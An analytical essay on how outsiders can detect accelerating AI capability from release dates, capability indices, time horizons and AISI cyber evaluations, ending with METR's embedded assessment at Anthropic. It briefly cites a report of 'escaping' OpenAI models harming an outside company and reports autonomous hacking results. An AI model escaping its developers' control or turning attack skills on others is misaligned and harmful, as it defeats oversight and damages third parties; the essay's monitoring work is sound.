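# Model releases, coding-tool adoption and security advisories as early warnings of change in AI capability

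## What an early warning has to do

An early-warning indicator is a quantity that people can measure regularly and that changes before an event they cannot observe directly. Economists use building permits this way because builders apply for a permit before they start to spend, so a fall in permits precedes a fall in construction. Analysts would like a similar indicator for the abilities of AI models. If models are about to become much better at writing software, or at breaking into it, governments, security teams and researchers want to know before the consequences reach them.

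Most of these people work outside the handful of companies that build the strongest models. They cannot observe capability directly, so they watch what is public: the dates on which companies release models, the speed at which programmers take up AI coding tools, and the number of software vulnerabilities that researchers and vendors disclose. They hope to detect a capability change, meaning a rise in what the best existing models can do, or in the speed of that rise, whether or not those models are public. Including unreleased models causes most of the difficulty, because a release date records when a company decided to give customers access to a model that already existed.

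### Why outsiders work from indirect signals

Developers learn what a new model can do before the public does because they test it first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the large developers' industry body, companies assess dangerous capabilities across the development process, before launch and during early controlled deployments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies run in-house, says that the public finds out at release or shortly afterwards, and that outsiders cannot tell whether models still in-house go through the same assessment.

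Companies also choose when to publish test scores, and typically do so when they release a model. As Mogensen and Stockton summarise in *Beyond benchmarks*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worries that a company could therefore have a much stronger model and publish nothing about it. Cotra proposes that each company publish its highest internal score on a fixed schedule, for instance every three months.

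When a company uses an AI system only internally, outsiders see few signs of it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list what makes a released system visible: its entry into the market, user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. A system that only employees use produces none of these. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that much of the data policymakers need will exist only within the companies, and that AI could take over a substantial part of AI research without anyone outside seeing it.

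New laws help regulators more than they help outside analysts. California's SB 53 requires developers to summarise the risks of internal use every quarter, but the summaries are confidential, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the law for independent verification. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of in-house models. The proposal covers both public documents and private reports to regulators, and outside analysts would benefit only from the public documents.

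*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what people in the field expect companies to do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. Participants also named forces that work against secrecy: the need to earn money from a model, leaks, and a culture of boasting. Twenty opinions are too few to settle how long companies will keep strong models to themselves, but the leaks and boasting do explain why outsiders know as much as they do.

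Leaks make poor indicators, because an indicator needs readings that can be compared with last quarter's. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerously widening gap between AI power and human control. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays from the same report that some unreleased models are said to be far more capable than public ones. That may well be true, but as Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) pointed out, the Axios report contained no comparable series of measurements, so an outsider can hardly judge how much weight the fears deserve.

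### What RAND found missing

The policy research organisation RAND reviewed the forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) in April 2026. The review, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, states the gap in one sentence: "We lack real-time indicators that would provide early warning of rapid capability gains." It asks for four things:

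- measurable proxies for AI's contribution to AI research, such as the share of code changes that AI agents complete, alongside measures of the overall pace of progress
- monitoring systems inside the companies, in standard formats, so that companies could later share the results with regulators or trusted evaluators
- reporting standards that let a company summarise its test results without giving away secrets
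- dashboards that combine leading indicators and go beyond computing power and test scores, for example by adding figures on how widely organisations deploy autonomous agents

The dashboards are the only part outsiders could start without the companies' cooperation, and each company has a competitive reason to wait for the others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also divides the work among companies, governments and third parties. If the companies don't cooperate, outsiders will have to infer from indirect signals how far each company has automated its research, which Sarma and colleagues say will be far less reliable than the company's own assessment.

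Even an insider with access to every test score would still have to interpret them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists unreliable measurement tools among the obstacles to forecasting capability, and gives the example of a model that scores 90% on a programming test but cannot build a working application.

### From training to visible effects

The usual history of a model runs through six stages, and the public signals attach to different ones.

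| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model and runs early tests | Almost nothing |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems work with the model | What the company chooses to disclose, and leaks |
| Limited access | Selected outside partners use the model | The announcement, if there is one; some vulnerability disclosures |
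| Public release | Ordinary customers can use the model, or anyone can download it | The release date and the published scores |
| Uptake | Programmers and firms adopt it | Coding-tool downloads, code records, revenue |
| Visible effects | More software, more discovered flaws, changed jobs | Vulnerability counts, economic statistics |

Release dates have a fixed place in this order, but coding-tool use occurs at two stages. The developer's own programmers may rely on a new model before release, when no public count includes them, and everyone else starts using it afterwards. Most adoption figures therefore describe models that have been on the market for a while.

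It is harder to say whether vulnerability disclosures come early or late. They are usually counted in CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), public records that each describe one software vulnerability, with an identifier and usually a severity score. Somebody has to find the flaw, report it and often wait for a repair before the record appears. Unreleased models can find flaws too, so a burst of CVEs may come before the public release of the model that caused it and still trail the model's ability by weeks or months. Other effects can also come before release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes harm to an outside company from models the public had never been able to use.

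Real histories differ from the table. Some models never leave the company, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats this as a normal case alongside release after internal use. Others are released only in reduced form. One researcher in the interview study expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper ones distilled from it (trained to imitate its output). The release date is then that of a weaker model than the one an analyst most wants to know about. Kwon and Casper note that companies can adjust in-house systems continuously, since no customer needs a stable version. Such a system may have no single date on which a new model arrived.

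### Existence, wide access and acceleration

"Warning of a capability change" can mean warning of any of three events, and a signal that works well for one may work badly for another.

Existence means the first time any model has a given ability, which probably happens inside the company that built it. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should respond to this event, because a model that can help to design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if it is not yet on sale. To date the event, an analyst needs a scale of ability. One of the two common scales is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, so it can compare old and new models even when the old tests are too easy to show differences between the new ones.

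The other scale is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. Testers time people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to the model, and estimate the length at which its success rate falls to the chosen level. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite a rise in the 50% time horizon for software and related research tasks from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues were describing AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

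Wide access is the point when many people can use the ability. For most purposes it begins with public release, but some releases restrict access more than others. A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, monitor customers and close accounts. It can't apply these controls to an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters and run them. An analyst worried about misuse by strangers may therefore care more about the first open-weight model with a given skill than about the first model of any kind to have it.

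Acceleration, meaning that progress has sped up, is the hardest of the three to catch because no single reading can show it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the best score on an index has been rising by one point a month and then starts rising by two. Published scores can be off by two points either way. The developer releases a model every three months, after using it in-house for two. The score published three months after the change reflects what the developer had at month one, when the new trend was one point above the old, which is within the error. The score published at month six reflects month four, when the gap was four points. An outsider who reads every score on the day it appears therefore detects the speed-up six months after it began. An insider with continuous measurements and the same error could have detected it soon after month two.

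Chan and colleagues separate evidence about how likely a dramatic acceleration is from evidence that one has begun. Data on bottlenecks, such as the computing power that experiments need, help estimate the likelihood. To detect the onset, they would watch how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms become more efficient. The share of research that AI does can mislead on its own. Sarma and colleagues warn that automation may be needed just to keep progress going at the present rate, in which case progress would not accelerate even with heavy use of coding agents (AI tools that write, run and change code over many steps with little supervision).

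### Lead time, hits and false alarms

A leading indicator moves before the change it is used to detect, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it. The labels belong to pairs of signal and event, and lead time makes them exact:

lead time = date of the event − date on which the signal could first be read

A negative lead time means that the signal came after the event, and the same signal can have different lead times for different events. In an invented example, a model has the ability in question when its training ends on 1 February. Staff begin to use it on 1 March, the company announces access for selected partners on 1 April, and the public gets it on 1 June. The April announcement has a lead time of 61 days for wide access and minus 59 days for the ability's existence. The June release has a lead time of zero for wide access and minus 120 days for existence.

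An early warning is useful only if its lead time is longer than the time needed to respond. Two months may be enough to patch a company's servers but is far too short to pass a law. Slow publication can use up the remaining lead time. Bengio and colleagues published an interim update because the field was changing too quickly for an annual report.

Lead time describes only the times a signal worked. To judge its reliability, an analyst must also count the times it failed. A hit is a signal followed by the event within a stated period, a miss is an event that came without the signal, and a false alarm is a signal that no event followed. All three depend on how large a jump counts as an event and how long the analyst waits for it. An analyst who decides this afterwards can turn almost any false alarm into an early hit. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" because thresholds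 are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their meaning when a model crosses them. That is a fair objection to tying policy to a threshold, but an analyst still needs to write one down in advance to find out whether the indicator works.

### How much one signal should change an estimate

Bayes' rule turns these error rates into a change of belief. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9:

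odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the change has happened, divided by the probability of seeing it if the change has not.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has changed, and then sees a signal that is twice as likely if it has changed as if it hasn't. The odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. If the signal were ten times as likely under a change, the odds would be 10:9 and the probability about 53%. So when the starting estimate is low, even a fairly good signal leaves the analyst unsure whether the pace has changed. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% would take a signal 81 times as likely under a change.

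Frequent false alarms make a signal much weaker evidence of change. A signal that appears in 80% of the periods with a change and 40% of the periods without one has a likelihood ratio of 2. If it appeared in only 8% of the periods without a change, the ratio would be 10, even though the signal would catch no more real changes. A model release that the company would have made on that date whether or not capability had changed has a ratio of 1, so an analyst who put the probability of a change at 10% before the release should keep it at 10%.

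The absence of a signal is also evidence, and the same arithmetic applies. If a signal appears 80% of the time when capability has changed and 40% of the time when it hasn't, the likelihood ratio for its absence is 20% over 60%, or one third, which lowers the estimated probability of a change from 10% to about 3.6%. This inference is safe only if the 80% is right. When a company can hold back the model that would have set off the signal, the true figure may be much lower, and the signal's absence is then only weak evidence about whether anything has changed.

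## Counting releases: what the calendar alone shows

Release dates are easy to collect because companies announce them. An analyst can use them as an indicator by tracking the release interval, the number of days between one counted release and the next. A shrinking interval might mean that developers are improving their models faster. But the result depends heavily on which releases the analyst counts, and analysts have made very different choices.

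### Building a series

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 releases from seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. It includes flagship text and reasoning models, leaves out image, video and embedding models, and counts models launched on the same day as one release. The mean interval between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 up to July.

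A broader count gives much shorter intervals. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers ten developers and reports intervals of 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025. A search service generated the report automatically and nobody reviewed it, so the decimals deserve little trust. Still, the gap between 14 days and 4.3 days for 2025 is too large to come from clerical errors, and exists because the two sources counted different things.

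A third count differs in trend as well as level. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) is an investor's analysis of a model catalogue kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It finds about 20 releases a month from major developers, with no change in that rate since November 2025. By contrast, Segreto's interval nearly halved from 2025 to 2026. Both could be right if most of the speed-up had happened by November, but an analyst who had followed only Tunguz's series would have seen no acceleration.

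The rule about same-day launches affects the count more than it seems to. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which count as one release under Segreto's rule and three without it. In March it had released GPT-5.4 on the 5th and the smaller Mini and Nano versions on the 17th. If small models count, those are two releases under the same rule, but they would have been one if OpenAI had launched all three models on the same day.

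Analysts also have to choose which date to use. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI dates its publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later.

The last choice is between the mean interval and the median. When someone adds up the intervals in a series, all the dates in the middle cancel out, so

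mean interval = (last date − first date) / (number of releases − 1)

The mean therefore only restates the number of releases and doesn't show how they were spaced. The median does depend on the spacing, and one long pause hardly changes it.

Even careful counters miss releases. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) almost 20 points above the better Llama 4 model. Yet Segreto wrote that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, and SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), a count from June, made the same claim. The claim is wrong, although one missing release barely changes an average over 67.

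### More companies, more releases

Suppose that seven companies each release a model every 56 days, at different times. Together they produce seven releases in 56 days, or one every 8 days. If only three of them were in the race, there would be one every 19 days. So the industry's interval can fall from 19 days to 8 without any company working faster, just because four more have joined. Statisticians call this a composition effect. In general the companies' rates add up, and a rate is one divided by an interval:

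1 / industry interval = 1 / interval of company A + 1 / interval of company B + …

Segreto thinks this effect largely explains his industry-wide figures. Each company releases models far less often than the seven combined, but the two leaders have also sped up. Anthropic's mean interval between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years. Google's mean interval grew in 2026.

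By his own numbers, the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, account for roughly half of the latest increase. The seven companies together released about 7.1 flagships per hundred days in 2025 and 12.5 in 2026, a rise of 5.4. Anthropic's rate rose from 1.8 to 3.4 and OpenAI's from 1.9 to 2.9, a combined rise of 2.6. The arrival of new competitors can't explain this half of the increase, because it came from two existing companies that each released more often.

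### Whether Anthropic sped up

The same effect can occur within one company when it adds product lines. Anthropic sells its small, middle and large Claude models as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and it added the Fable line in June 2026. The release dates in Epoch AI's September 2026 table let readers count each line's releases separately.

They also reproduce Segreto's figures. Anthropic had six release dates in 2025, spanning 273 days, and six between February and June 2026, spanning 145. Dividing each span by five gives 55 and 29. This calculation leaves out the intervals that cross New Year, which were long ones. With them the means are 66 and 36, so the speed-up survives. It does not survive every change in what counts as a release:

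| What counts | Successive intervals, in days | Faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Every release date, small models included | Mean of 55 in 2025, 29 in 2026 to June | Yes, almost twice as fast |
| Opus only, from Opus 4 (May 2025) to Opus 5 (July 2026) | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 | Somewhat |
| Sonnet only, from Claude 3 Sonnet (February 2024) to Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | 112, 124, 125, 87, 130, 141, 133 | No |
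| First model of each whole-numbered generation, from Claude 1 (March 2023) to Fable 5 (June 2026) | 119, 233, 448, 383 | No, slower than in 2023 |

Since early 2024, a new version of Sonnet has come out about every four months, with one exception. Anthropic as a whole releases more often because Opus updates come closer together and there are more model lines to update. An analyst can defend any of these counting rules, and two of the four show no acceleration.

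The trend in OpenAI's record depends just as much on which releases are counted. Segreto reports that the interval between OpenAI's releases fell by a third from 2025 to 2026. But the numbered series from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, counting GPT-5.3 Codex as the 5.3 step, has intervals of 98, 28, 56, 28, 49 and 77 days, with no clear trend.

SwiftAlerts tried not to count new version numbers as progress, so it left out minor updates, although it kept some models with decimal numbers, such as Opus 4.8. It found six Anthropic releases and five OpenAI releases in the year to mid-2026. Over the whole period, Anthropic's annual rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. Six releases a year is one every 61 days, about twice Segreto's interval. The two sources also disagree about Google, which released models rapidly in the second quarter of 2026 according to SwiftAlerts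 but slowed down in 2026 according to Segreto.

### Why shorter intervals need not mean faster progress

Suppose the interval between releases really has halved. The pace of progress is the average improvement per release divided by the average interval. If each model also improves on the last by half as much as before, the pace hasn't changed.

Something close to this happened among the record-setting models on the ECI, those that scored above every earlier model. In Epoch AI's table, five records followed OpenAI's o1-mini between September 2024 and August 2025. They came 66 days apart on average, and each raised the top score by about 2.7 points. Seven more followed by June 2026, 44 days apart on average, but each added only about 1.8 points. An analyst who looked only at the dates would have reported that the frontier was advancing 50% faster, although the top score rose by roughly 15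 points a year in both periods.

Companies have several reasons to release smaller improvements more often. Segreto points out that developers stopped saving everything for one annual flagship and began to sell intermediate versions. They can make that change only once, so he distrusts his own extrapolation, in which the seven companies together release a model every day by about 2029. He also argues that a company that slows down loses paying customers to its rivals within a quarter. He offers no data for this, but if it is even partly true, competition alone would keep the intervals between releases short whether or not research is going well.

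Many releases are not meant to advance the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored about 15 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released twelve days earlier. Epoch's table, which runs to 13 August, lists nearly 60 models from 2026, and only four of them set a record. Tunguz finds that jumps of at least three points on Artificial Analysis's index come about 3.5 months apart. At 20 releases a month, that is about 70 releases for each jump.

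More frequent releases can make steady progress look like acceleration, even in the scores. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a company's best internal model improves by one point a month. If the company releases every six months, its best public score is on average three points behind. If it switches to releasing every two months, the average gap shrinks to one point. The public scores gain two extra points during the switch, which an outsider may mistake for faster progress. Epoch AI guarded against this in its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, by repeating the analysis with lines drawn from each record to the next instead of a staircase, and its main conclusions held either way.

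The business professor Ethan Mollick, whose remark prompted the SwiftAlerts count, made a serious argument for the other side in June 2026. He argued that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, the companies with this ability should release models and products at a rising rate. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts adds that engineers at both companies use their company's coding tools to build the next model, so each release helps the next one arrive sooner.

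The mechanism is plausible, and the counts that show a speed-up at these two companies fit it. As SwiftAlerts acknowledges, they also fit more funding, better management or a decision to release more often. Suppose an analyst thinks faster releases are 90% likely if AI is speeding up a company's research, and 60% likely if it isn't, because of competition and new product lines. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a starting probability of 10% to about 14%. The ratio would be much higher only if faster releases were rare without self-improvement, which is hard to believe given the ordinary business reasons for them.

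### How long a model stays in the lead

Some analysts count only the releases that become the new best model. This excludes small models and minor updates, and it comes closer to measuring what matters, which is how long it takes somebody to build a better model.

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days from its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models led the index between GPT-4 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Tunguz, in another analysis, puts the average lead at 41 days.

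In Epoch's September table, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, one OpenAI model replaced another. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported all 17 as the lead changing hands and as a sign of much fiercer competition. But OpenAI held the top position from December 2025 to June 2026 through four successive models, so their short times in the lead are little evidence of how quickly its rivals were catching up.

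The leads have also stopped getting shorter. Starting with GPT-5's in August 2025, successive leads lasted 61, 42, 23, 56, 28, 49 and 47 days. Anthropic's Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June 2026 and still held it 65 days later, when the table ends. In those 65 days Epoch added twenty newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and none scored higher. By Segreto's count, this was the busiest year for releases so far.

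Counts of leaders can change in retrospect, because Epoch treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests. When Epoch published its analysis of GPT-4's lead, Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, so GPT-5.5 Pro was still the leader. By September the recalculated scores were 162.5 and 161.7, which put Fable 5 ahead from the date of its release. Someone who relied on the earlier scores would have learned of the change months later.

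### Forecasting the next date

Prediction markets let people bet on release dates. A typical contract pays one dollar if a company releases a named model by a given day, so a price of 70 cents means traders put the chance at about 70%. A correct forecast helps anyone who has to prepare for wide access to the model. If the price jumps a week before the release, it gives seven days' warning of the release but no warning before the model exists.

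A forecaster may also predict release dates well while knowing very little. Between 5 February and 24 July 2026, the intervals between Anthropic's model releases were 12, 58, 42, 12, 21 and 24 days. Someone who predicted, on any day in that period before the last release, that Anthropic would release a model within 60 days would have been right every time, without needing an opinion about what the models can do.

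Contracts that name a particular model are harder to forecast correctly, but they depend on what a company calls its products. An accurate forecast of a release date also doesn't show how much capability will change. The top score on the ECI rose by six points when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. But when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, the best of its three models scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, which had come out in April.

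## Capability scores by date, and what unreleased models add

To see how large each improvement was as well as when it came, analysts plot models' scores against their release dates. The slope of a line through the data is the pace of progress in points per year, and progress accelerates where the line gets steeper. Most analysts include only the models that set a new record score when they were released.

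To draw the line, they choose the two numbers a and b in

score = a + b × time

that make the squared vertical distances between line and points as small as possible in total. The slope is b. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts take their logarithm first. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

doubling time = ln 2 / slope of ln(time horizon)

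A slope of 2.08 per year, for instance, gives a third of a year, or four months.

A trend line that can bend always fits past scores at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable parameters, so a better fit is poor evidence of acceleration. A stricter test is to fit each line to only the earlier scores and check which best predicts the later ones.

### Four measures and eight curves

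In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI ran this kind of test on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a measure Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a coding test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools.

The two indices that Epoch built for the study rest on a model from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates an ability θ for each AI model, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question, from the assumption that

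probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. The method estimates difficulty and ability together, so it can put two models on the same scale even if their tests only partly overlap.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line, the slowest-growing, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The curves in between were a line with one possible break, several curves whose slope keeps rising, and separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

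Epoch fitted all eight curves to a handful of early scores and measured how far each one missed the scores of the following six months, a period it had chosen in advance. It then added one more model to the data and repeated these steps. It also reran the test leaving out one observation at a time to see whether the winning curve changed, and it counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

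Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and on those three the pair of separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because companies have not trained their models for such a restricted test, but Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

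The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about what happens next. Several of the ever-steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and they imply very different rates of future progress. The test also can't isolate the cause, because developers began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the same few months. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically.

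Epoch's study also came late, 581 days after OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. An analyst could have run the test sooner, but even at the end of March 2025 only three record scores lay on the steeper line.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, and describes the rise since then as linear. So the public scores of all companies together show one acceleration, in late 2024, and no clear second one by the summer of 2026.

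### AISI's shrinking doubling time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9.

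The 4.7-month figure described the whole period since late 2024, most of which had passed when AISI made its November estimate. If the 4.7-month figure is right, hacking ability had been growing at the faster rate for about a year before AISI's estimate reflected it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

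These measurements are careful but rest on limited evidence. AISI uses an 80% success threshold and gives each model 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The February estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any one model's result, since leaving out any single model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's data on software tasks.

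But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Because there were no harder tasks for the models to fail, the results don't give a reliable upper limit on either model's score.

AISI also found a jump in capability between two versions of the same model, which a release calendar could not have shown. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint. It completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

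### How long a speed-up stays hidden

Suppose the top ECI score has been rising by 15 points a year and the pace doubles to 30. The distance between the old line and the new one is

gap = (new slope − old slope) × time since the change

which here grows by 1.25 points a month. The lines are 4 points apart after 3.2 months. Smaller changes take much longer to show:

| New pace, compared with 15 points a year | Growth of the gap per month | Months until the gap is 4 points |
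|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.4 points | 10.7 |
| 1.4 times | 0.5 points | 8.0 |
| 2 times | 1.25 points | 3.2 |
| 3 times | 2.5 points | 1.6 |

The smallest gap that a single score can show convincingly is about four points. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. With intervals this wide, a score on the new line would have to be more than 3 points above the old line for its whole interval to be above that line, and the old line is itself an estimate.

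One high score could still be a single unusually good model, so an analyst needs several. Say that a record arrives every six weeks, starting on the day the pace changes, and that each score has an independent error of 3.2 points either way at 90% confidence. The standard error of a fitted slope is

standard error of one score / √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their mean)

After three months and three scores, the 90% interval around the new slope is 18 points a year either way, too wide to distinguish a true pace of 30 points a year from 15. After four and a half months and four scores, it shrinks to 11 points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish them. Detecting a speed-up of only 1.4 times would take nine months and seven scores.

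Real delays are longer, because models scatter around any trend for reasons other than measurement error and record scores don't arrive at regular intervals. Any months of internal use before release add to the delay.

### Where the time horizon runs out

METR's time horizon should be well suited to detecting a change in pace, since the doubling time would halve if progress became twice as fast. But METR has too few long tasks. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported an extremely wide range of possible values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, because METR struggled to find tasks hard enough to test it. The article noted that small changes in the tests could have meaningfully altered the result.

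Mythos Preview then had a measured horizon of roughly 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR's tasks cover. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy. At one doubling every four months, the frontier would have gone from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours to 16 hours in less than two months.

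Above such a ceiling, models with true horizons of 20 and 80 hours get nearly the same reading. If progress sped up at that point, the measured curve would still flatten, and an analyst could mistake the acceleration for a slowdown.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the ceiling exists only because METR's headline measure uses a 50% success threshold. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%. That is correct for METR's tasks in the spring of 2026, but raising the threshold delays the ceiling only for a limited time. AISI already used an 80% threshold and a token limit, and the same generation of models still reached the end of its suite.

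On 20 November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update on public models. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### One point above the line

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called AECI. It uses the same statistical method but adds non-public benchmarks, according to *Claude Mythos #3* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic can also score models it hasn't released.

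Anthropic fitted a line to the capability scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 without a public release, scored 5.8 points above that line, a level the trend would have reached about five months later. Opus 4.7, a weaker model that followed it, scored 1.0 point above the line, which is within the error. Epoch's table of record scores has no entry for Mythos Preview, so people who relied on the public index didn't see this one data point.

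Commentators interpreted the jump in opposite ways. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* accepted the jump as real and converted it into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. No test suite had tasks long enough to check the 87-hour figure.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was more cautious because Mythos Preview was a single data point and METR's time horizon was still roughly on trend. The Mythos Preview result could have been a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the effect of a one-time increase in computing power.

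Mowshowitz relays a version of the catching-up argument from the investor and writer Ramez Naam. Naam argued that Mythos Preview broke the trend of Anthropic's models on Epoch's scale, but only moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. Mowshowitz answered that Claude had always done relatively badly on this index, so suddenly doing well on it broke a trend that mattered. Anthropic said the gains came from human research, with little help from AI.

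Arithmetic supports Todd's caution. If Anthropic's pace had risen to 1.9 times 13.6 points a year in October 2025, its best model would have been about 6 points above the old line six months later. A one-off jump of 6 points, followed by progress at the old pace, would have produced the same score. By October 2026, the faster pace would put its best model 12 points above the old line, while the one-off jump would still leave it 6 points above. The calculation is rough because Anthropic's line already included some models from after October 2025, but it shows why nobody could tell in April which explanation was right without scores from the next models.

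### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got those scores by placing the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

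Besides test scores, METR saw figures on training compute, headcount, the efficiency of training methods, code output and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate is a judgement based on all the evidence, of which AECI is the measured part. AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). By that measure, Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

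METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with substantial uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, it would now be about 1.2 times the old pace without that use of AI.

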